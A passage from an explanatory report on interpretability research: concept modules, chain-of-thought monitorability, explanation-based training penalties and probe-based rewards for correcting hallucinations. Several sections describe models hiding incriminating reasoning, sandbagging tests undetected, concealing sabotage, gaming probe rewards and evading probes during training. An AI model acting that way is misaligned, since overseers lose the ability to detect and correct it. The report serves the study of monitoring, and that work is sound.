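Even a constant gap in loss could take proportionally more compute to close as models improve. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss to zero. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.8 nats and the rest falls as C^(−0.15), where C is compute. If the interpretable model is always 0.02 nats worse, it needs about 41% more compute to match an ordinary model with a loss of 2.2, and about twice as much to match one with a loss of 2.0. The increase is larger in the second case because only 0.2 nats of reducible loss remain, compared with 0.4 in the first.

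Steerling-8B can't show how much extra compute the module requires, because the experiment included no otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without it. The researchers used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Guide Labs presents this error of 0.11 nats as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models in advance. A 4% error is small for a forecast that reaches three orders of magnitude beyond the data. But at the slopes in the diffusion pair, 0.11 nats corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute, so a forecast with this accuracy could not detect whether the module required 20% or even 50% more compute.

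Comparisons with other organisations' models are no more precise. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6. The six models that Guide Labs chose for comparison, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, averaged 57.8. The company says its model is ahead of those with comparable budgets. It does beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which both used about twice the compute, but LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model also listed at about twice the compute, scored 61.8. These models differ in their training data as well as their design. Steerling-8B scored 44.4 on school mathematics problems, against 13.1 for LLaMA2, largely because a late phase of its training included extra mathematics. In a trial run of that phase, training on just 10 billion tokens of a mixture with added mathematics and code raised the score from 14.0 to 32.8.

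### Do the concepts drive the output?

A concept module with no other drawbacks would still be worth little if its concepts were just labels on a computation that works differently. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises this objection to how Guide Labs trains the model, which is to produce activations that match human labels. The post calls this an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The model might learn to display the right concepts without relying on them.

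The exactness of the split of each score, which Madsen and colleagues emphasise, answers less of the objection than it seems to. Since ε is defined as whatever k̂ and û leave out, the parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. The amount left in ε is what matters. During training, the researchers randomly removed part of ε so that the model would learn to work without it. In the finished model, concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to each score, but this includes the unknown concepts, which nobody has named. Removing ε altogether would have forced the figure to 100%, but the researchers kept it because capability suffered too much without it.

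They also discuss a related failure called concept leakage, in which a concept's activation starts to carry information unrelated to its name. If "Mediterranean cuisine" also encoded whether the text was formal, its label would be misleading even though its contribution was real. To limit this, they sometimes replaced the model's own known-concept activations with the correct labels during training. In pretraining, they gradually lowered the replacement rate from 100% to 50%.

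The researchers directly tested whether concept vectors influence the output by adding them to the activations of a late pretraining version of Steerling-8B. The target concept's average score in the resulting text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the writing got worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly they were pushed, a problem the researchers link to rarer concepts. They attributed this to the model not having encountered such changes in pretraining, and they added a later phase of training with steering.

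Even if every concept worked perfectly, the module would explain only the final step. It could show that the model wrote "olive" because the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" was active, but not why the transformer activated that concept, because the transformer is as opaque as any other.

### Keeping the written reasoning readable

Many current models are simpler to inspect because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Another language model can read this text and flag signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Unlike Guide Labs, OpenAI tries not to train directly on the signal it inspects. If training punished a model for writing about cheating, the model might stop writing about it and still cheat. Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect that text from this kind of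 pressure.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports a large set of experiments on how well chain-of-thought monitoring works. Monitorability means how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, and the researchers measured it with 13 evaluations. In some, they changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. In others, they tested whether it could identify the steps the model had taken or predict a result such as cheating. The basic score multiplies the share of problems the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of problems and clears 80% of harmless cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought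 worked substantially better than reading only actions and answers.

In these experiments, OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it had to reason for longer. This is plausibly because a smaller network can do less of the work in its activations and has to write more of it down.

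The computation needed to write an answer is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose that a model with 100 billion weights solves 70% of a set of problems by writing 1,000 tokens for each, and that a model with 20 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens to do as well. The small model then uses 1.6 times as much computation. OpenAI calls this kind of extra cost a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for the capability that a developer gives up. With the same 1.6-fold budget, the large model could have written 1,600 tokens and perhaps solved 73% of the problems, so a developer who chose the small model would lose three percentage points. (These figures are invented too.)

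OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. But it trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was well off the trend, perhaps by chance. It tested capability only on problems similar to those in training and did not account for waiting time, which could matter to customers if the small model has to write several times as much. A cheaper option may be to ask a follow-up question, such as whether the model used a hint, and read the reasoning it writes before replying. This improved monitoring more than reading only the replies did, and the operator pays for it only in cases that seem to need a closer look.

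The trade-off between capability and monitorability varies. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers, did not noticeably reduce monitorability. On smaller open models, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and inconsistent link between capability and monitorability. As one model with 4 billion weights improved, it became easier to monitor on coding problems but harder to monitor on mathematics. Training a smaller model only to follow instructions made it highly monitorable, but its performance fell substantially.

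Measuring the link is difficult. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that one apparent decline in OpenAI's earlier results was a statistical artefact. The original method ran each problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, and kept the problems where the behaviour of interest was more common with the hint. A problem where the hint has no effect will still pass this filter about half the time by chance, and a monitor can't find evidence of an influence that doesn't exist. The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether the hint had an effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor. With this correction, the late stages of one training run had too few valid problems to show whether monitorability had fallen.

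A newer decline in monitorability looks more serious. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so longer reasoning did not generally make up the difference.

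OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. A better-behaved model should receive fewer flags, but a model that reveals less could also receive fewer. OpenAI has added monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

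Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons for the decline. Developers have to supervise the messages that models send to people and other AI systems, and models now mix these messages with their reasoning, so it's harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating what they write. And better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. That last change could make the monitorability tax less worthwhile, because a small model is easier to monitor only as long as it needs to write its reasoning down.

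## Can explanations be used to train a more accurate model?

Explanations cost money, but developers might earn it back by using what they learn to train a better model. They mostly hope to find shortcuts, like the scanner's mark on the X-rays. As another example, suppose every husky photo in a training set comes from a kennel that stamps a tag in the corner. A classifier can get all of them right by looking for the tag, but it will then miss untagged huskies and may call a tagged poodle a husky.

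Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it also happens in real systems. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that detected hip fractures by relying on the type of scanner. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that was meant to prioritize high-risk pneumonia patients but had learned that asthma lowers the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had received better care.

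A saliency map might reveal that the model relies on the tag. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the tag should appear bright and the dog dark. A developer who sees this can change how the model is trained instead of removing the tag from the photos.

### Adding the explanation to the training objective

In the method of Ross and colleagues, a person first marks the pixels that should not matter. The mark A is 1 for an irrelevant pixel and 0 for any other. Training then minimises

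Σ −ln p(correct class) + λ₁ · Σ (A · g)² + λ₂ · Σ θ².

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, summed over all images. In the middle term, g is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to each pixel. This penalty grows when the model is sensitive to pixels that the person marked as irrelevant. The last term is standard regularization, which keeps the model's weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the two penalties.

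A small example shows why the prediction loss isn't enough. Suppose a model applies the sigmoid function to w₁ · (dog features) + w₂ · (tag) to get a probability p, and that p = 0.9 for a tagged husky photo. The prediction loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, whether the model relies on the dog features or the tag. The gradient for the tag is w₂(1 − 2p). If w₂ is 3, the gradient is −2.4 and its square is 5.76. If w₂ is 0.3 and the dog features make up the difference, the square is only 0.058. Both models fit the label equally well, but the penalty is much smaller for the one that relies on the dog features.

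The formula shrinks gradients for irrelevant features but does not enlarge them for relevant ones. Ross and colleagues designed it this way because a confident model can have small gradients even for features it should use, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They used gradients instead of LIME because training has to recompute the explanations repeatedly. On images of handwritten digits, computing a gradient took 0.000045 seconds and a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds. At those speeds, explaining 50,000 images once would take about two seconds with gradients and 21 hours with LIME.

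Their main test added a decoy to these digits, a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without decoys.

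Developers normally choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out validation data. If those data contain the same decoy, this procedure favours no penalty, because using the decoy raises the score. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss.

"Right for the Right Reasons" also tests a method that doesn't need people to mark the pixels a network should ignore. The method trains one network, marks the pixels where its gradients are largest, and trains another network to avoid relying on those pixels. On the decoy digits, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, although some later networks used the squares again. A person still has to examine the networks and decide which one bases its predictions on the right features.

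### When does the penalty pay off?

In an invented task with two equally common classes, a decoy feature matches the label in every training case but is random after deployment. The true feature matches the label 90% of the time both during training and after deployment.

| | Data like the training data | Data in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (uses the decoy) | 100% | 50% |
| Constrained model (uses the true feature) | 90% | 90% |

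Using the true feature would not improve the ordinary model's training accuracy, because the decoy already predicts every label. The constraint lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the original data and raises it by 40 in use. A developer who tests only on data like the training data will conclude that the constraint made the model worse. That conclusion is correct if the decoy still works in most cases in use. If it works in a share s of cases and is random in the rest, the ordinary model scores 50% + 50% · s, which is higher than the constrained model's 90% when s is above 0.8.

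Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, ran this kind of comparison on real chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the other, and the researchers reversed this pattern in the test data. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction from which the X-ray was taken as the decoy. They also ran both tasks without any decoy.

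They tried Ross's penalty and GradMask, a similar penalty on gradients outside a marked region. ActDiff, their own method, makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises the network if its activations differ between the image and the copy. As a control, they trained a network on the shuffled copies. This control uses the same marked regions but no explanation. The table gives AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

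| Training method | Heart, decoy reversed | Heart, no decoy | Pneumonia, decoy reversed | Pneumonia, no decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Nearly all the gains came when the decoy was reversed, as expected from the invented example. An AUROC of 0.20 is worse than guessing because the reversed decoy points to the wrong answer. On data without a decoy, the methods' effects varied a lot. ActDiff lowered AUROC by 0.30 on the heart task and 0.16 on the pneumonia task, while GradMask lowered it by almost nothing. Ross's penalty, which had worked very well on digits, didn't help on either X-ray task.

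The control, training on shuffled copies, is the most important row for judging explanations. Under the shift, it did better than both gradient penalties on both tasks, although its results varied widely between runs. But it did no better than guessing on pneumonia without a decoy, so a hospital that isn't sure whether its data contain a shortcut would be safer with GradMask.

Viviano and colleagues also helped all the methods by tuning them on validation data that had the same reversed pattern as the test data. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such data, and faces the problem of choosing λ₁ that Ross described.

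### A better map without a better model

If shortcuts cause a model to fail, and saliency maps reveal shortcuts, then models with better maps should fail less. Viviano and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the most influential pixels overlapped with the region an expert would use. Networks with more overlap generalized better on synthetic images of crosses, but there was no such relationship on the X-rays.

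In the pneumonia test with the decoy reversed, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best overlap, at 0.08, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. A developer who chose between the two by their maps would have picked GradMask, the worse classifier.

The researchers suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the marked region and then respond to similar patterns outside it, which makes the map look bad even though the network learned from the right place. A map can also look perfect when the network relies on a decoy. If one scanner produces images with higher contrast, for example, the decoy is in the lungs themselves, so a map of it highlights the lungs. The study used small datasets and extreme shifts, so the relationship may be stronger elsewhere. But a penalty on the map directly rewards better-looking maps,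 so an improved map is weak evidence that the penalty worked.

### Can people find a shortcut that they don't suspect?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew where the decoy was. Adebayo and colleagues studied the more realistic case of a developer who receives a faulty model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, then trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. They called a network faulty if adding the same signal to other images made it choose the contaminated class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

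When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the saliency maps highlighted it. The maps failed on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Maps of networks without defects also often highlighted a tag that the network was ignoring, so a developer who trusted them might spend weeks fixing a problem that the model didn't have.

The study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions.

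Among people without a warning about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 in the control group and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only the TCAV group's median fell below the middle of the scale, to 2. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't already suspect a shortcut.

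*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more positively, that some post-hoc explanations may effectively detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Both findings could be right, since an explanation can contain information that people overlook. Adebayo and colleagues also tested only image models and three families of explanation, so other tools, such as sparse autoencoders used to spot spurious correlations in text, may do better.

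Training with marked regions partly avoids the problem. A person who outlines the dog in each photo doesn't need to know that the tag exists, because the penalty applies to everything outside the outline. But the outline doesn't help if the kennel's camera gives every husky a blue tint, because the tint is also inside the outline.

### Is it the explanation that helps, or the marking?

If outlining an object takes 30 seconds, marking 10,000 photos by hand takes 83 hours, and a radiologist's time costs much more than that of someone outlining everyday objects. Viviano and colleagues warn that such marks exist only in some fields and can be expensive to obtain. Developers may not have to mark every image, however. In a toy task with coloured squares, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, to make a network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough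 when every training batch included some marked images.

Anyone who has paid for the marks can also use them without an explanation. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an updated penalty against this alternative. The method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that is enough to preserve the prediction. If the most important region lies outside the marked object, the training objective penalises the model for relying on it. It also penalises other regions outside the object that add support for the prediction. To save computation, the method does this only every tenth training step, and only for images that the model already classifies correctly and confidently.

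The researchers also used the same marks in two simple augmentation methods, which train on altered copies of the images. One sometimes blanks out the background, and the other pastes the object onto a background from another photo. The figures below are accuracies on ordinary test images, averaged over three runs. CLIP, ViT and ResNet-101 are widely used image networks.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better of the two augmentations | Explanation penalty |
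|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 73.1% |

The explanation penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but an augmentation method beat the penalty in three of them. On average, ordinary fine-tuning scored 64.2%, the better augmentation 68.0% and the penalty 68.6%. So a developer who tried both augmentations and kept the better one would get most of the penalty's benefit without computing any explanations.

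These gains appeared without any deliberate shift between training and test data, which seems to contradict the invented example. The difference is probably that the decoy in that example works perfectly on all data of the original kind, while many background patterns in a real dataset are accidents of the particular training photos and don't hold even in test photos from the same source. Ignoring these patterns doesn't reduce test accuracy, and the model can learn from the marks which ones to ignore.

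Chen and colleagues also trained an agent to tap buttons on a phone screen, using 936 example tasks with a box around each correct button. The agent tapped correctly 84.6% of the time after ordinary training, 86.2% after augmentation based on the boxes, 87.7% after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct taps, and 89.2% after training with the explanation penalty. The researchers call this study preliminary because they ran each method only once. The four percentages match 55, 56, 57 and 58 correct taps out of 65, so each method may have produced only one more correct tap than the previous one.

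Reweighting, which makes rare training examples count for more, is a cheaper alternative that neither Viviano's study nor Chen's tried. In the heart task, about 10% of the 5,542 training images broke the link between collection and disease. If each of those images counted nine times as much as the others, the collection would no longer predict the disease. The developer would only need to know which collection each image came from, which is usually on record, and nobody would have to draw anything. But the model would depend heavily on about 550 images. Reweighting also cannot help when the decoy matches the label in every training case, because there are no exceptions to emphasise, whereas a penalty or an altered background still can. And the developer has to know what to balance, so an unsuspected shortcut is as much of a problem for reweighting as for explanations.

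### Training on explanations without human marks

A developer can avoid marking by training on signals from the model itself, such as rewards taken from a probe on a language model. In an early example, *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems* (Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2023) used explanations to remove the pixels that didn't support the correct class, then classified what was left. Accuracy on STL-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, rose from 66.3% to 97.6%. But the method computed the explanations for the correct class even on test images, so the filter already depended on the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and meant only to find out whether an ideal explanation would help.

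Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, removed this flaw. They first train an ordinary classifier and compute a SHAP map for the correct class of every training image. They then add a second network that learns to predict these maps from the image alone. A new final layer makes the decision using both the original classifier's features and the second network's internal summary of the map. The objective is

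prediction loss + λ · (error in the predicted map),

so the model needs neither the right answer nor SHAP once it is in use. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. The gains ranged from 0.24 points (98.76% to 99.00%) to 4.72 points (91.07% to 95.79%), both on STL-10 and without any distribution shift.

The baseline was the original classifier without the second network. Since the second network has nearly the same architecture as the first, the improved model is about twice as large, and a larger model might have gained some of this accuracy without any maps. Setting λ to 0 would test this by keeping the second network but removing the maps from the training objective, but the researchers only searched values from 0.2 to 1.4. They also compared IMPACTX with two related methods that add a branch to the network, and it beat both in every case, by as little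 as 0.17 points. The maps also take a lot of computation. Each one requires 2,000 model evaluations, so a training set of 50,000 images requires 100 million.

Attribution-guided augmentation uses explanations to decide which parts of an image to hide. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called SS-CA. Suppose a network recognises swans only by their heads. SS-CA searches for the regions whose removal pushes the prediction most strongly towards a competing class, replaces them with a blurred filling, and trains the network on the altered image, still labelled "swan". The network then has to learn about necks and wings too, and no person has to decide whether the head was a legitimate clue.

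Some of the reported gains are large. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, rose from 71.4% to 77.1%. Its accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object rose from 31.6% to 49.7%. The gains were smaller with other networks, and ResNet-101's accuracy fell slightly on the original photos, from 79.01% to 78.93%, while rising by 1.6 points on renditions. Training took 1.54 times as long as usual.

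Most of the improvement with CLIP seems to come from the filling. When the researchers chose regions with Grad-CAM, a common kind of saliency map, accuracy on renditions rose by only 0.1 points. Their own search for decisive regions raised it by 3.1 points, and the new filling added another 14.9. They didn't test the same filling on randomly chosen regions, so it's unclear how much of the 18-point gain required an explanation and how much would have come from blurring random parts of the training images.

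## Can signals inside a language model be used to correct its answers?

When a language model hallucinates, for example by inventing a date or a court case, its activations often differ from those it has when it states a fact it knows. A probe trained on these activations can detect some hallucinations, so a developer could use it to choose between several answers, prompt the model to correct itself, or train the model to make fewer mistakes.

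The simplest way to use such a signal is to choose among several answers. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on puzzles that require combining given numbers into an equation with a given result. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether a solution was right. When the probe picked one of 16 solutions to each puzzle, 67.0% of its picks were right, compared with 54.9% when they took the first solution. The probe adds very little computation, but the model has to generate 16 solutions instead of one.

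### Rewarding a model with its own probes

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, to correct its own factual errors. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

To collect labels, the researchers first had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, several times each. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found nearly 5 million checkable claims in the answers and looked them up on the web. About 23% were unsupported. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw these claims. They then trained four probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations.

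The training, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards, works as follows:

1. Gemma writes a long answer.
2. The localisation probe marks the words that make up each checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a citation.
3. The classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is false. A score of 0.7 or more counts as doubtful.
4. In a separate conversation, Gemma decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the doubtful claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts at each claim.
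5. A correction probe or a retraction probe scores each attempt.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely in future.

In one answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the correct year is 2019. Gemma added that it was not aware of a blocked merger in 2005 and told the reader to check the source. This counts as a good retraction, although it doesn't give the right year.

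Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections, and adjusted it during training to keep the share of corrections at about 60%. They also used the original Gemma to check whether each attempt was readable and specific, because the probes would not necessarily penalise gibberish or a vague apology.

### How much of the improvement is in the model?

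The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Most of this reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. The figures below are averages over three training runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma, no probes running | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
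| The same, not counting false claims that it put right | 7.4 |

Training alone removed 10% of the false claims. Another 35% disappeared because Gemma could read its own corrections as it wrote, which seems to have made it more careful and kept it from building on earlier errors. The corrections and retractions themselves removed another 13%. Of the 9.6 false claims that remained in an average answer, the probes caught 5.4 and Gemma corrected 3.1, but it also spoiled 0.9 true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Without the probes running at answer time, the trained model would achieve only 10 of the 58 percentage points.

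Training still mattered, because the original Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of only about 31%. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions, which is the fairest alternative because it uses the same expensive labels. With the probes running, it reached 39%. Without them, the fine-tuned model hallucinated as much as the original. (They evaluated only one such run.)

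The probes also worked better than a text-based alternative, in which Gemma graded its own attempts from 1 to 10. The untrained model made 256 attempts at each flagged claim. When the probes were used to choose among them, Gemma properly fixed or retracted about 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% when its own grades were used. Its activations therefore contained information about the quality of the attempts that was missing from its grades.

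The 58% fall in hallucinations includes claims that Gemma retracted as well as those it corrected. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and mishandled the rest. Before training, Gemma left roughly 30% to 45% of wrongly flagged true claims alone. Afterwards it left almost none alone, probably because it was never rewarded for maintaining a claim. In about 3% of answers, the inserted text disrupted what followed. Asked about the case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma first corrected a detail, later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then kept retracting whatever it said about it.

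Side effects elsewhere seem small. When no corrections were inserted, the trained Gemma made as many checkable claims as before, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics results are weaker evidence because the researchers' test software gave the original Gemma 23.3 on one benchmark where Google had reported 83.8, and a test that measures so little of the model's ability could fail to detect a decline.

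Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the training may have taught Gemma to give answers that Gemini mistakenly grades well. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

### What does the 90-fold saving leave out?

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes made each rewarded attempt about 90 times cheaper to grade. The first 300 training steps required 9.8 million grades. Grading with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in web searches, at 3.5 cents per search, before charges for reading and writing text. Computing the rewards with probes took 128 graphics processors 12.4 hours and cost $3,818.

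The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data used to train the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. If each batch check and each grading also cost 3.5 cents, labelling cost about $58,000 in search fees. Including this cost, the saving for a single training run would be between five- and sixfold. It would approach 90-fold only if the developer reused the probes for many runs, but a new model would probably need new probes.

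### A higher reward without a better result

A probe only approximates the grader it was trained to match, so training a language model against the probe can favor answers that the probe scores higher than the grader would. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Yeung and Ramaswamy saw this happen with the probe that had been good at choosing solutions. When they used its score as the reward, accuracy fell by 22 or 25 percentage points, depending on which version of the model they started from. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that correlated with correct solutions in the probe's training data. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of a program that checks the arithmetic prevented the drop. No such program exists for most factual claims, which is why Goodfire wanted a probe.

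*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a negative result from robotics that involved no training. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with success in Octo-Base, a model that controls robots. A program then chose among candidate movements using a reward based on the features. The chosen movements had much higher rewards than random ones, but the robot completed only one of four simulated tasks, no more than when the program chose at random. It completed three with the researchers' own sampling method and all four when Octo ran normally. Four tasks are very few, and since Octo already succeeded at all of them, the experiment could not have shown an improvement over it.

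Gemma's training may have avoided such a collapse because of the extra checks on readability, the larger model or the limited number of steps. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which mattered.

### Can a probe still be a monitor after training against it?

If a developer trains a model on a probe, the probe may also stop working as a monitor. Critics raised this concern, known as "The Most Forbidden Technique", about Steerling-8B's concept labels.

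Suppose two of a model's activations are (3, 0) whenever it is guessing, and a probe reads only the first. Training that penalises the probe's score can make the model guess less. But it can instead change the activations to (0, 3) and make later layers use the second one. The model then guesses as often as before, but the probe reads zero.

Goodfire replies, in the post accompanying its paper *Features as Rewards*, that its method blocks this second route. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the score unless the text changes too. Prasad and colleagues then tested the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. Gemma properly handled about 55% of the false claims it had caught, whether the probes used those activations or the frozen copy's to choose among its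 attempts. They accept that more training might change this. A frozen copy also doesn't stop a model from learning to write text that the probe wrongly scores highly.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested the riskier arrangement. They trained models against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, and let the training signal act directly on the activations. When the probe stayed fixed, training moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary, but the models remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after each training step, harmfulness fell substantially, and the versions they selected kept at least 95% of the original benchmark performance. However, the models behaved oddly. They rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as innocent ones. One answered a question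 about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A newly trained linear probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

The Zurich and Tübingen team froze the probe and let it read a changing model, whereas Goodfire had its probe read a frozen copy of the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, compared Goodfire's arrangement with continuously updated probes in the same harmfulness setting. Using the frozen copy led to less harm than updating the probes, at equal usefulness, and left the concept easier to monitor.

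Probes can deteriorate even when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when a model was trained with a coding reward, and refitting the probe raised it only to 0.792. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with rewards that taught them to bluff about logic problems. A probe from before training still ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores for false cases had all risen, so the probe accepted 55% to 98% of false cases at its original threshold. Operators therefore have to recalibrate a probe after any substantial training, and a study that blames a probe's decline on evasion should include a control run with an ordinary reward.

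The design of the probe also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models easily evaded probes that averaged over an answer or read only its last token, because answers grew longer during training. The researchers switched to probes that learn which parts of an answer to weight most heavily.

### Removing a concept during training

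Instead of rewarding good behaviour, a developer can prevent a model from using an unwanted concept while it learns. Casademunt and colleagues did this in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning. In its simplest form, ablation replaces an activation vector x with

x − (x·v)v,

where v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The training data stay the same, but the model has to fit them without that direction, so it may behave differently on new cases.

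Fel and colleagues used related ablation methods as baselines, and their image experiments show the effect most clearly. In their training photos, water birds always appeared on water and land birds on land. In the test photos, birds could appear on either background, and accuracy in the worst group was only 51.6% after ordinary training of the whole network. When most of the network was kept fixed, removing the background direction gave nearly the same accuracy as training on balanced photos.

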